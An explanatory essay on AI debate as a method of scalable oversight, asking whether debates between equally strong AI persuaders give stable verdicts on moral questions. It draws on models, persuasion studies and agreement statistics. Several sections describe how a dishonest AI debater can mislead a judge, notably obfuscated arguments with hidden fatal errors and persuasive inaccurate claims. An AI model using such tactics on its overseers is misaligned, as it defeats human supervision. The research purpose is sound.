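# Do debates between equally strong persuaders give stable moral verdicts?

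## What it means for a debate's verdict to be unstable

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another AI system, gives a verdict by picking the winner. AI safety researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A person who couldn't work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which side has the better case. Most experiments have used questions with known answers, but the procedure doesn't require them. Two systems can also debate whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect a stranger. A verdict is unstable if it could easily change when the same systems debate the question again or a different judge hears the debate.

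The blogger Scott Alexander's 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes what this can feel like for the person judging. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted it. This went on for several more rounds. At each point, he agreed with whichever author he had read last.

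He escaped by reading other fringe historians. Several of them were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another, so at least some arguments that had seemed practically proven to him were wrong. His conclusion is a point about probability. Let $T$ mean that a claim is true and $C$ that the reader finds the argument for it convincing. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(T\mid C)}{P(\text{not }T\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid T)}{P(C\mid \text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}$$

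If false arguments convince the reader as often as true ones, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and hearing the argument shouldn't change his confidence in the claim. Alexander doesn't think this holds everywhere. He trusts his own reason in most matters, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. His account is a personal recollection rather than an experiment, but it identifies the condition under which a debate gives the judge no information about which side is right.

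### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, bet that this condition mostly fails. In their proposed debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The scheme depends on what they called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

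Irving and colleagues used the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge goes back and forth much as Alexander did, but stops when the debate reaches a point that the judge can assess and the losing side can't counter. Irving and colleagues said explicitly that debate isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. They suggested asking judges for their opinion at several points to see whether it settles.

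The debate about passports could instead have been about heat, jet lag or the price of the flight. All the possible exchanges form a branching tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argued that one path is enough if strong debaters choose it, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was best. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) explained that a skilled loser would have steered towards any path it expected to win, so its loss on this path is evidence that the other paths wouldn't have changed the result. The case for debate therefore assumes that verdicts are stable. If the judge chooses Alaska after a second debate on the same question, then the path through passports was poor evidence about the rest of the tree.

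Some of the optimism about debate came from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. If a fast, error-free algorithm replaces the human judge and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. In that idealised game, the question alone determines the winner.

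Real debaters don't play perfectly, and luck slightly affected the results even in the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image contained, taking turns to reveal single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. After six pixels, the judge chose correctly for 88.9% of images, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The programs chose their moves by a partly random search. This randomness favoured the liar, which could try nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the judge was right for 87.7% of images. The difference is small, but the task had a right answer and evidence that neither side could fake.

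Irving and colleagues wrote that a sceptic could accept that debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, yet doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. People show belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may have no reply that works. Irving and colleagues listed possible remedies, including a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, and asked other researchers to run experiments on moral questions with biased judges. Irving and Askell later described debate as an amplifier that could remove a good judge's errors or worsen a bad judge's biases. They suggested, as "only intuition", that the effect depends on whether the judge's ability is above some threshold.

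### How an accident could settle a verdict

Suppose two advocates can each make almost any side of a moral question convincing to a particular judge. One side may still have better reasons, a difference that later sections call the merit gap. But if both cases sound excellent, the merit gap has little effect on how the judge feels at the end, and the verdict depends mostly on something else.

When the debaters are equally strong, the verdict may depend on which side the judge favoured before hearing anything. A strong leaning produces steady verdicts, whether or not they are good ones. If the leaning is weak, the verdict depends on accidents, such as a vivid example that an advocate might not think of next time, a point that went unanswered, or the order of the speeches. Zachary Kenton, who co-led a set of debate experiments at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine in *Debate May Help AI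 Models Converge on Truth* that language models are susceptible to inconsequential features such as which debater spoke last.

Win-or-lose rules may even encourage debaters to take risks that make the verdict depend more on chance. Irving and colleagues observed that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, which worsens the expected score but improves the chance of winning. They expected debaters facing a win-or-lose verdict to do the same. A losing debater might find a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or might gamble on something misleading. They suggested having the judge award points on a scale, so that a reckless move would lower a debater's expected score.

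We have partial evidence of how close current AI systems come to making any side convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat a group of elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for a charity.

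Volume seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage. They wrote 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. More worrying for a judge, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart, which is close to the condition Alexander described.

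"Almost any side" would still be an exaggeration. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, so slightly more than half did not. Each conversation also had a single persuader and no opponent, and the persuaders argued for one fixed stance on each issue, so the experiments didn't test the same system on the opposite side. An opponent might have caught the inaccurate claims, as intended in the 2018 proposal, or might have overwhelmed the participant with just as many claims of its own.

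### Re-readings, runs and judges

Three different events can change a verdict, and it is easy to blame one for the work of another.

The smallest change is a re-reading, in which the same judge decides again on the same transcript. Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so an AI judge can give different verdicts on identical text. People can too, though testing them is harder because they may remember their first verdict. The rate at which verdicts change on re-reading is the noise floor.

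A run is one generated debate. Each new run has new speeches but keeps the same question, advocates, rules and judge. Comparing verdicts across runs bears most directly on the claim that one path is evidence for the whole tree. The judge also decides afresh on each run, so the result includes the noise floor. If a judge changes its verdict on 10% of re-readings and 12% of new runs, the new speeches have had little effect. If the figures are 2% and 40%, the verdict depends heavily on which debate the judge heard.

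The remaining possibility is that a new judge, either a different person or a different AI model, reads the same transcript. Irving and Askell tried this informally. They staged a debate between two human experts, one of them lying, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, and then showed the finished transcript to several other people. All of the judges picked the honest expert. Irving and Askell warned against treating this as data, and agreement among readers of one transcript does not show what a second run of the debate would have produced. In an earlier attempt, which took many hours, they had let the debaters take back moves to arrive at the best possible transcript, which would remove some of the chance effects of a single run.

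The effect of order needs a separate test, called an order reversal, in which the judge sees the same arguments with the two sides in the opposite order. This works when both advocates write each round without seeing what the other is writing. If the second speaker is answering the first, the exchange no longer makes sense after the swap, because the reply comes before the speech it answers.

### Why evenly matched advocates need not split the verdicts

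The 2018 proposal calls for debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger advocate could tell lies that the other can't refute. The simplest way to match them is to use one model for both sides, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two advocates are evenly matched if each wins about half of their debates across many questions, with both arguing both sides.

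A debate between two equally strong advocates can have a stable verdict, even though each advocate wins about half the time. Suppose two copies of a model, X and Y, debate 100 questions twice each, swapping sides for the second debate. If the judge always picks the same side of a given question, whoever argues for it, X wins one of the two debates on every question, or 100 of the 200 debates. If the judge ignores the speeches and tosses a coin, X again wins about 100. The win rate therefore doesn't show whether the verdict on a particular question would be the same if the debate were run again.

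An experiment on moral and opinion questions supports this. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate one another in every pairing before a single AI judge, and treated a win rate of 0.5 as parity between debaters. Across the repeated debates on a question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time on average. The researchers suspected that the judge's prior beliefs explained much of this consistency. They had also dropped every question on which any of the four models changed its own answer when the wording changed, which probably removed many of the most evenly balanced questions.

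### Judging without an answer key

Researchers can test a debate on a factual question by checking the verdict against the known answer. In a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, described in Quanta Magazine, AI judges answered comprehension questions about a story that only the debaters had read in full. The judges were right 76% of the time after hearing debaters trained to be persuasive, and 54% of the time with no debate. The experimenters could calculate these figures only because they knew the right answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that results from questions with clearly right and wrong answers may not carry over to nuanced grey areas.

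Irving and Askell pointed out that people want debate for problems where no other source of truth exists, so nobody can measure whether it gave the correct answer. They advised starting with subjects where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge doesn't, but for most moral questions no experimenter knows the answer. They also expected some moral disagreement to persist between individuals and between cultures even if everyone had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Two judges who disagree about the doctor's case may therefore hold different values, with neither making a mistake. Different values can't explain why one judge gives opposite verdicts on two runs, since the judge's values haven't changed in between.

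Without an answer key, an experimenter can still check whether a verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter. Irving and Askell take an example from research on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly assigning them white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name, so an experimenter could check whether a few rounds of debate make the name matter less. Similarly, the verdict on whether the doctor should break a confidence shouldn't depend on which advocate spoke last or which of two runs the judge happened to hear. Passing this test proves little, though, because a judge who ignored every speech and voted by prior leaning would always pass.

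## Theory: when equal persuasive strength should make verdicts random

A simple model shows how two strong advocates might leave a verdict to chance, and which assumption produces that result. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to real debates. Advocates A and B argue opposite sides of a question, and A wins if

$$d+s(e_1-e_2)>0$$

The number $d$ is A's head start, which is the merit gap in favour of A's side plus the judge's leaning towards it. The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two advocates' luck in that run, such as whether a vivid example happened to come up. Each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both advocates have the same persuasive strength, $s$. In this version strength multiplies luck, so a lucky speech by a stronger advocate moves the judge further.

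The difference between two independent draws of luck has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so

$$P(\text{A wins})=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If A wins each run with probability $p$, two runs agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, because either A wins both or B does. With a head start of $d=1$, the results are:

| Strength $s$ | Chance that A wins | Run agreement |
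|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The head start is the same in every row, but the same side wins almost every time in the top row, while the debate in the bottom row is nearly a coin toss. When $s$ is large, run agreement is roughly $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2\pi}(d/s)^2$, so doubling both advocates' strength cuts the agreement above one half by about three quarters.

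Only the ratio of $d$ to $s$ affects the verdicts, so if A wins 76% of runs, the cause could be a small head start with a little luck or a large head start with a lot of luck. The verdicts also can't show what the head start consists of. A value of $d=1$ could mean that A's side has better reasons and the judge is neutral, or that the reasons are equal and the judge leans towards A. It could also mean that B's side has better reasons, with a merit gap of −1, but the judge leans towards A by 2. With $s=0.25$, A wins 99.8% of runs in all three cases, so a very stable verdict can go to the side with worse reasons.

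An experimenter could separate merit from leaning by using judges who start on opposite sides. If a judge who leans towards A picks A in 98% of runs, and one who leans equally far towards B picks A in 24%, their positions on the bell curve are 2.05 and −0.71. The leanings cancel in the average, 0.67, which corresponds to A winning 75% of runs before a neutral judge. This works only if the leanings are equally strong and both judges respond to the speeches in the same way, and neither condition is easy to check.

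### What extra strength might do

An AI system could also become more persuasive by drafting many arguments and using only the best, in which case strength might not multiply luck. Suppose that each advocate drafts $N$ arguments, knows exactly how persuasive the judge would find each one, and uses the best. A then wins if $d$ plus the quality of A's best draft exceeds the quality of B's best draft. Whether a larger $N$ makes verdicts more or less random depends on how common outstanding drafts are.

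If quality follows a normal distribution, outstanding drafts become rare so quickly that both advocates end up with nearly the same quality. For large $N$, the best of $N$ drafts approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard description of maximum values, with a scale of $1/\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The gap between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is $\pi/\sqrt3\approx1.81$ times that scale. The gap between the two best drafts therefore has a standard deviation of about

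$$\frac{1.81}{\sqrt{2\ln N}}$$

This is 0.60 for 100 drafts and 0.34 for a million. As the gap shrinks, the fixed head start matters more, and verdicts become more stable.

Outstanding drafts are more common with an exponential distribution, where each extra point of quality divides the number of drafts that reach it by about 2.7. The best draft keeps improving as $N$ grows, but the typical gap between two best drafts settles at 1.81. With a still heavier tail, such as one where the chance of a draft exceeding quality $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, the gap grows in proportion to the cube root of $N$, so one advocate's best draft will often be far better than the other's.

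The table gives A's chance of winning for $d=1$, with run agreement in brackets. The distributions start with somewhat different spreads, so the relevant comparison is along each row.

| Quality of drafts | 1 draft each | 1,000 drafts each | 1,000,000 drafts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.98 (0.95) | 0.99 (0.99) |
| Exponential | 0.82 (0.70) | 0.73 (0.61) | 0.73 (0.61) |
| Heavy tail, $1/x^3$ | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.57 (0.51) | 0.51 (0.50) |

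So two equally strong advocates can produce nearly certain or nearly random verdicts, depending on the tail of the distribution. A normal distribution seems plausible if all competent arguments for breaking a patient's confidence sound much alike. A heavy tail seems more plausible if one draft in a thousand contains an analogy that changes how the judge sees the question.

An experimenter could find out how the persuasiveness of drafts is distributed without running any debates, by having the judge rate many drafts for the same side and measuring the gap between the top two. As the number of drafts grows, the average gap shrinks under a normal distribution, stays the same under an exponential one, and widens under a heavy-tailed one. Ratings from 0 to 100 would spoil the test because the best drafts would all score near the top, so the judge would have to compare drafts in pairs or rate them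 on a scale with no upper limit.

The two sides may also have different numbers of good arguments. If A can draw on twice as many as B, all from the same distribution, and the sides don't differ in any other way, then A has the best argument two thirds of the time. This is true for any $N$ and any shape of tail, so run agreement stays at 0.56 however strong the advocates become.

Strength could also widen the merit gap. Supporters of debate hope for something like this because they expect stronger debaters to be better at exposing each other's errors. Suppose A's side has better reasons, with a merit gap of 1 at $s=1$, but the judge leans towards B by 2. If strength multiplies the merit gap and leaves luck and the judge's leaning unchanged, A wins 24% of runs at $s=1$, 50% at $s=2$ and 98% at $s=5$. Run agreement falls from 0.64 to 0.50, then rises to 0.97. An experimenter who stopped at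 $s=2$ would conclude that stronger debaters make verdicts random, even though further increases in strength would let A's better reasons outweigh the judge's leaning.

If strength multiplies merit and luck equally, A still overtakes B, but A's chance of winning rises only to 71% at $s=10$ and never goes above 76%. Greater strength eventually makes the judge's leaning irrelevant, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck relative to merit.

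These possibilities would be hard to tell apart from verdicts alone. It would help if judges also reported how far ahead the winner was, on a scale that stays the same across experiments. If strength multiplies luck, then as the advocates improve, the average margin on a question stays the same but the margins vary more from run to run. If advocates choose among drafts of normally distributed quality, the average also stays the same, but the margins vary less. If the merit gap widens, the average moves towards the same side for judges of every leaning.

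### Economists' models of competing persuaders

The threshold model doesn't specify where luck comes from or how the judge responds to a speech. Economists have studied both questions, usually for disputes about facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model the parties supply verifiable information, so a doctor's advocate, for example, could omit a threat recorded in the patient's notes but couldn't invent one.

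A judge who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because they can be suspicious of whatever a party leaves out. When the judge lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition generally isn't enough. But according to Milgrom and Roberts, if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. Two advocates who can't both win seem to meet that condition well.

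If every relevant fact comes out in every run, the judge always has the same facts, which removes one source of luck. In a moral dispute, this helps only with the factual part. It is possible to verify whether the patient made a threat, but not whether a stranger's safety outweighs a promise of confidentiality. Even on the facts, the judge must be able to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which participants in the British policy experiments mostly couldn't do.

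Persuaders can also deliberately make verdicts depend on luck. In a standard example, a prosecutor chooses which test investigators run. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor picks a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It flags 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it flags. The judge reasons correctly, but luck determines which innocent defendants are convicted, because the prosecutor deliberately chose a noisy test. A defence lawyer who could order a more accurate test would do so, and that would remove the luck.

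However, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition can increase or decrease how much information comes out. They identified a condition on the kinds of evidence available to each persuader that ensures competition reveals at least as much as collusion would, whatever the persuaders want the judge to believe. Roughly, each persuader must be able to add any missing information, no matter what the others reveal. The defence lawyer who can order any test meets this condition, but one who can only repeat the prosecutor's test might not.

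Some laboratory evidence supports the optimistic case. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single persuader with two competing persuaders who took turns revealing information publicly. As theory predicts, single persuaders used noisy evidence and their audiences followed their advice. Competing persuaders revealed more information in total.

The judge in Gentzkow and Kamenica's theory uses Bayes' rule correctly and knows how reliable each piece of evidence is. That is demanding even in a dispute about facts. For a purely moral claim, it is also hard to say what the evidence would be evidence of. A test for guilt can be right 90% of the time, but an argument that promises bind even when lives are at stake has no known error rate. A judge could treat arguments as evidence about what he or she would believe after longer thought, but nobody would know how reliable that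 evidence was.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, describe a less sophisticated judge. Their court takes evidence at face value, without asking who produced it, how much they spent, or what they might have left out. In one version, the court's odds of guilt after hearing both sides are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\times\frac{f(R_p)}{f(R_d)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the court's belief in guilt beforehand, and $\varphi$ represents the truth, which is above one half when the defendant is guilty and below it otherwise. $R_p$ and $R_d$ are the resources that the plaintiff and the defendant spend, and $f$ increases with spending. Good evidence is easier to produce for the side that has the truth in its favor, but the other side can overcome this by spending enough. If both sides spend equally, the last fraction is 1, however much they spend. Skaperdas and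 Vaidya point out that both sides in a lawsuit can greatly increase their legal spending without changing either one's chance of winning. Here, unlike in the threshold model, equal increases in strength don't make the result more random.

The way the court turns its belief into a decision determines whether the verdict is random. Suppose $\pi=0.5$, $\varphi=0.6$ and both sides spend the same amount, so the court ends up 60% sure of guilt. If it convicts with a probability equal to its belief, which Skaperdas and Vaidya compare to tossing an unfair coin, the plaintiff wins 60% of the time and run agreement is 0.52. If it convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not, the plaintiff always wins.

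The plaintiff's chance is also 60% if the court uses the more-likely-than-not rule but the parties don't know its initial belief and consider every value equally likely. The parties are then uncertain about which judge they will get. Rerunning the case before the same judge would always give the same verdict, but two judges chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time. An outsider who saw one verdict per case couldn't distinguish this court from the one that tosses an unfair coin.

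Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider a case where each side finds a convincing piece of evidence by chance, with a probability that rises with its spending. Suppose the two pieces cancel out if both sides find one, and the court convicts only if the plaintiff has evidence and the defendant has none. If each side succeeds with probability $h$, the chance of conviction is $h(1-h)$, which is 25% at $h=0.5$, 9% at 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. The chance that two runs give the same verdict rises from 0.63 to 0.84 and then to 0.98. The verdicts become more stable as both sides become stronger, but only because their evidence almost always cancels out and leaves the court with its initial belief.

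A judge who takes arguments at face value is probably the most realistic one in this literature, and the assumption is no less plausible for moral questions. The role of the truth is harder to carry over, because the model would have to assume that better moral reasons are easier to argue for, at least when both sides put in the same effort. People who disagree about whether debate works on moral questions largely disagree about that assumption, and the model has to take a value of $\varphi$ as given.

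### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even if honest arguments are usually easier to make, a judge may be unable to recognise one. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, such as evasive debaters and ambiguous language, but couldn't fix one that they called obfuscated arguments. In *Debate update*, they explain that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error, even though neither debater knows where it is.

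They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from a factoring challenge. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factors by picking a value $X$ and claiming that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof also contains a mistake, and that he can't locate it either. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They found the physics versions much harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

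The dishonest debater can create the same difficulty for a false claim $F$ using logic alone. He picks a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. He then keeps splitting each claim into two in a similar way. After five rounds there are 32 small claims, of which 31 are true.

If the judge has time to check only one claim, chosen at random, and accepts the argument when that claim holds up, the dishonest debater wins 31 of every 32 runs. Run agreement is 0.94, so the verdict is very stable but almost always wrong. If the debaters instead ask the judge to estimate whether the argument contains an error, the honest and dishonest cases look almost identical. The verdict then depends on how suspicious the judge already was of long arguments, or on how confident each debater sounded.

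Barnes and Christiano found that the judge in these debates often couldn't be expected to assess the smallest steps as accurately as needed. Two of their honest physics arguments had around 30 steps each when less than half of each had been worked out. To favour the honest debater at the smallest steps, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A judge is even less likely to be 99% confident that a promise made under pressure binds less than one made freely.

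Because it is often unclear whether a statement counts as true, they had debaters argue over which of two answers was better, one change that does suit moral questions. But they also say that debate can examine knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and handles knowledge from experience of many cases poorly. An experienced doctor may be right that a patient is serious about a threat, yet be unable to break the judgement into steps that a layperson could check.

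Barnes and Christiano suggested that judges could still trust an argument if it was robust, meaning that many errors would be needed to make its conclusion false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a mathematical condition in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version of debate, one AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. This continues until the claims are small enough for the human judge to decide directly. When the prover is right about the direction of an error, it earns points in proportion to the error's size.

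The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of 32 claims is false and neither system can identify it, the estimator can give each claim a 1 in 32 chance of being false. The prover can't identify a badly wrong estimate, so it gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

But the estimator can use the same low-confidence approach against a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require correct arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, however errors are introduced into the smaller answers, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. When $\rho$ is low, small doubts about the smaller answers lead to only small doubts about the overall answer. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem.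 Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error.

Their example is whether most studies show that a drug works. If two thirds of them do, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, must change sides to remove the majority. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies always removes the majority but affects any particular favourable study only one time in 4, so $\rho=4$. An argument with 30 steps that must all be correct has $\rho=30$, because an error in one random step always breaks the argument but affects any particular step only one time in 30. If each part is wrong 2% of the time, the conclusion about the drug is wrong at most 8% of the time, while the conclusion of the 30-step argument could be wrong 60% of the time.

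This kind of stability is a property of an argument's structure, but it affects how often repeated debates agree. If each of two runs reaches the wrong conclusion at most 8% of the time, they disagree at most 16% of the time. For the 30-step argument, the condition places no useful limit on disagreement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every smaller question correctly, comes out ahead against any estimator. This guarantee doesn't hold for unstable arguments, but an honest estimator can still do well on average against a dishonest prover, using a manageable amount of extra computation. The procedure is therefore more likely to reject a correct but unstable argument than to accept a false one. Both results concern average payoffs, so neither ensures the right verdict in every debate.

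The proof treats the human judge as an oracle that always answers the smallest questions correctly. A person who might answer the same question differently on a second reading doesn't meet that standard. Two judges with different values would be two different oracles, so a prover could be honest by one judge's standards and dishonest by the other's. Even if moral questions have true answers, we would need a reason to think that judges reliably know the answers to the small ones.

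The stability condition looks more promising for moral questions, though less so when they are finely balanced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it a natural requirement for fuzzy human judgements, since people should distrust an argument that depends on combining many imprecise claims very exactly. Moral cases often rest on several separate considerations, more like a collection of studies than a mathematical proof. The drug example works because the studies strongly favour one side. By the same calculation, if a share $q$ of equally weighted considerations favours one side, then $\rho=q/(q-\tfrac12)$. This is 2.25 when 90% of them favour that side, 11 when 55% do, and 26 when 52% do. On a finely balanced moral question, an honest prover could therefore lose whichever side it defended.

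## How to measure agreement between runs and between judges

Run agreement on a question is $R=p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the chance that side A wins a run. $R$ rises slowly as $p$ moves away from 0.5. If one side wins 70% of runs, $R$ is only 0.58, slightly above the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. For a set of questions, an experimenter has to calculate $R$ for each question and then average the results, because side A can have an overall win rate of 0.5 even if every question gets the same verdict in every run.

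In practice, nobody knows $p$, and putting the observed share of wins into the formula makes verdicts look too stable. With two runs and a judge who tosses a coin, the observed share is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the formula gives 0.75 on average. Counting matching pairs avoids this. If A wins $k$ of $n$ runs, the share of pairs that match is

$$\hat R=\frac{k(k-1)+(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If one side wins five of ten runs, the estimated agreement is 40/90, or 0.44. This is below one half because each run matches only four of the other nine. Over many sets of ten coin tosses, the estimate averages 0.50, as it should. The same calculation measures agreement between judges if $n$ is the number of judges who read one transcript.

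### Agreement by chance

Suppose two judges ignore the speeches and each answer "permissible" at random 95% of the time. They agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of transcripts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each judge gave each answer as often as before but chose independently of the other. For the two judges who ignore the speeches, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0.

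In a more ordinary case, two judges read the same 100 transcripts. One answers "permissible" on 60 and the other on 50, and they agree on 40 permissible and 30 impermissible verdicts. Then $p_o=0.70$, $p_e=0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.5=0.50$ and $\kappa=0.40$.

Fleiss' kappa handles any fixed number of judges. It takes the share of matching pairs on each transcript, averages these to get $\bar P$, and compares the result with the chance agreement implied by $\pi$, the overall share of verdicts for side A:

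$$\kappa_F=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2$$

If five judges read four transcripts and A gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 votes, the shares of judge pairs that agree are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8. A has half of all votes, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, and $\kappa_F=(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

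$D_o$ is the observed share of pairs that disagree, which is 0.2 in the same example. $D_e$ is the chance that two verdicts picked at random from all 20 differ, which is 10/19 because ten of the other nineteen go the opposite way. Alpha is therefore 0.62. Fleiss' formula gives a slightly lower value, 0.60, because it treats the pool of verdicts as infinite.

The choice matters more when verdicts are missing, as they will be if an AI judge sometimes refuses to answer. Alpha uses every transcript with at least two verdicts and weights each by the number it has, while Fleiss' kappa has to drop any transcript that lacks one. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared the two statistics on simulated ratings. With complete data, their values were practically the same. When the researchers deleted half the ratings at random, Fleiss' kappa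 was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios, and alpha by less than 1%. They also found that the standard formula for the margin of error on Fleiss' kappa gives too narrow a range, and recommended bootstrapping (recalculating the statistic on many random resamples of the data). With debates, the resampling should draw whole questions, since runs of one question aren't independent evidence about other questions.

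These corrections can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that in one set of questions, A wins 90% of runs on half the questions and 10% on the other half. In a second set, A wins 90% of runs on every question. Run agreement is 0.82 in both sets, but chance agreement is 0.50 in the first and 0.82 in the second, so kappa across runs is 0.64 in the first and 0 in the second. The judge may have good reasons for favouring the same answer throughout the second set, but kappa can't distinguish that judge from one who ignores the questions. An experimenter needs raw agreement to measure whether verdicts repeat, kappa to measure whether they depend on the question, and the share of verdicts on each side.

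*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different coefficient. One AI judge had a coefficient of 0.52, but an error-free scorer would have had the same value, because the coefficient depended largely on the mix of responses being scored. Zapf and colleagues likewise warn that kappas from different studies may not be comparable.

### Two questions that both end 50/50

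Alpha and the kappas also don't separate systematic bias from random effects, a limitation that matters more for debates. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes this limitation for alpha.

Suppose ten judges hear the same ten runs of a debate on whether a doctor may break a confidence, and each judge gives a verdict on each run, for 100 verdicts in total. They also hear ten runs of a debate on whether a nurse may lie to a dying patient. On both questions, each side gets 50 verdicts.

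On the doctor's question, the same five judges pick side A in every run and the other five always pick side B. Of the 45 pairs of judges, ten agree on A and ten agree on B, so judge agreement is 20/45, or 0.44. No judge ever changes sides, so run agreement is 1. On the nurse's question, all ten judges pick A for the same five transcripts and B for the other five. Judge agreement is therefore 1, and each judge's run agreement is 0.44.

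| | Doctor's question | Nurse's question |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for side A | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Judge agreement | 0.44 | 1 |
| Run agreement | 1 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between different judges on different runs | 0.44 | 0.44 |
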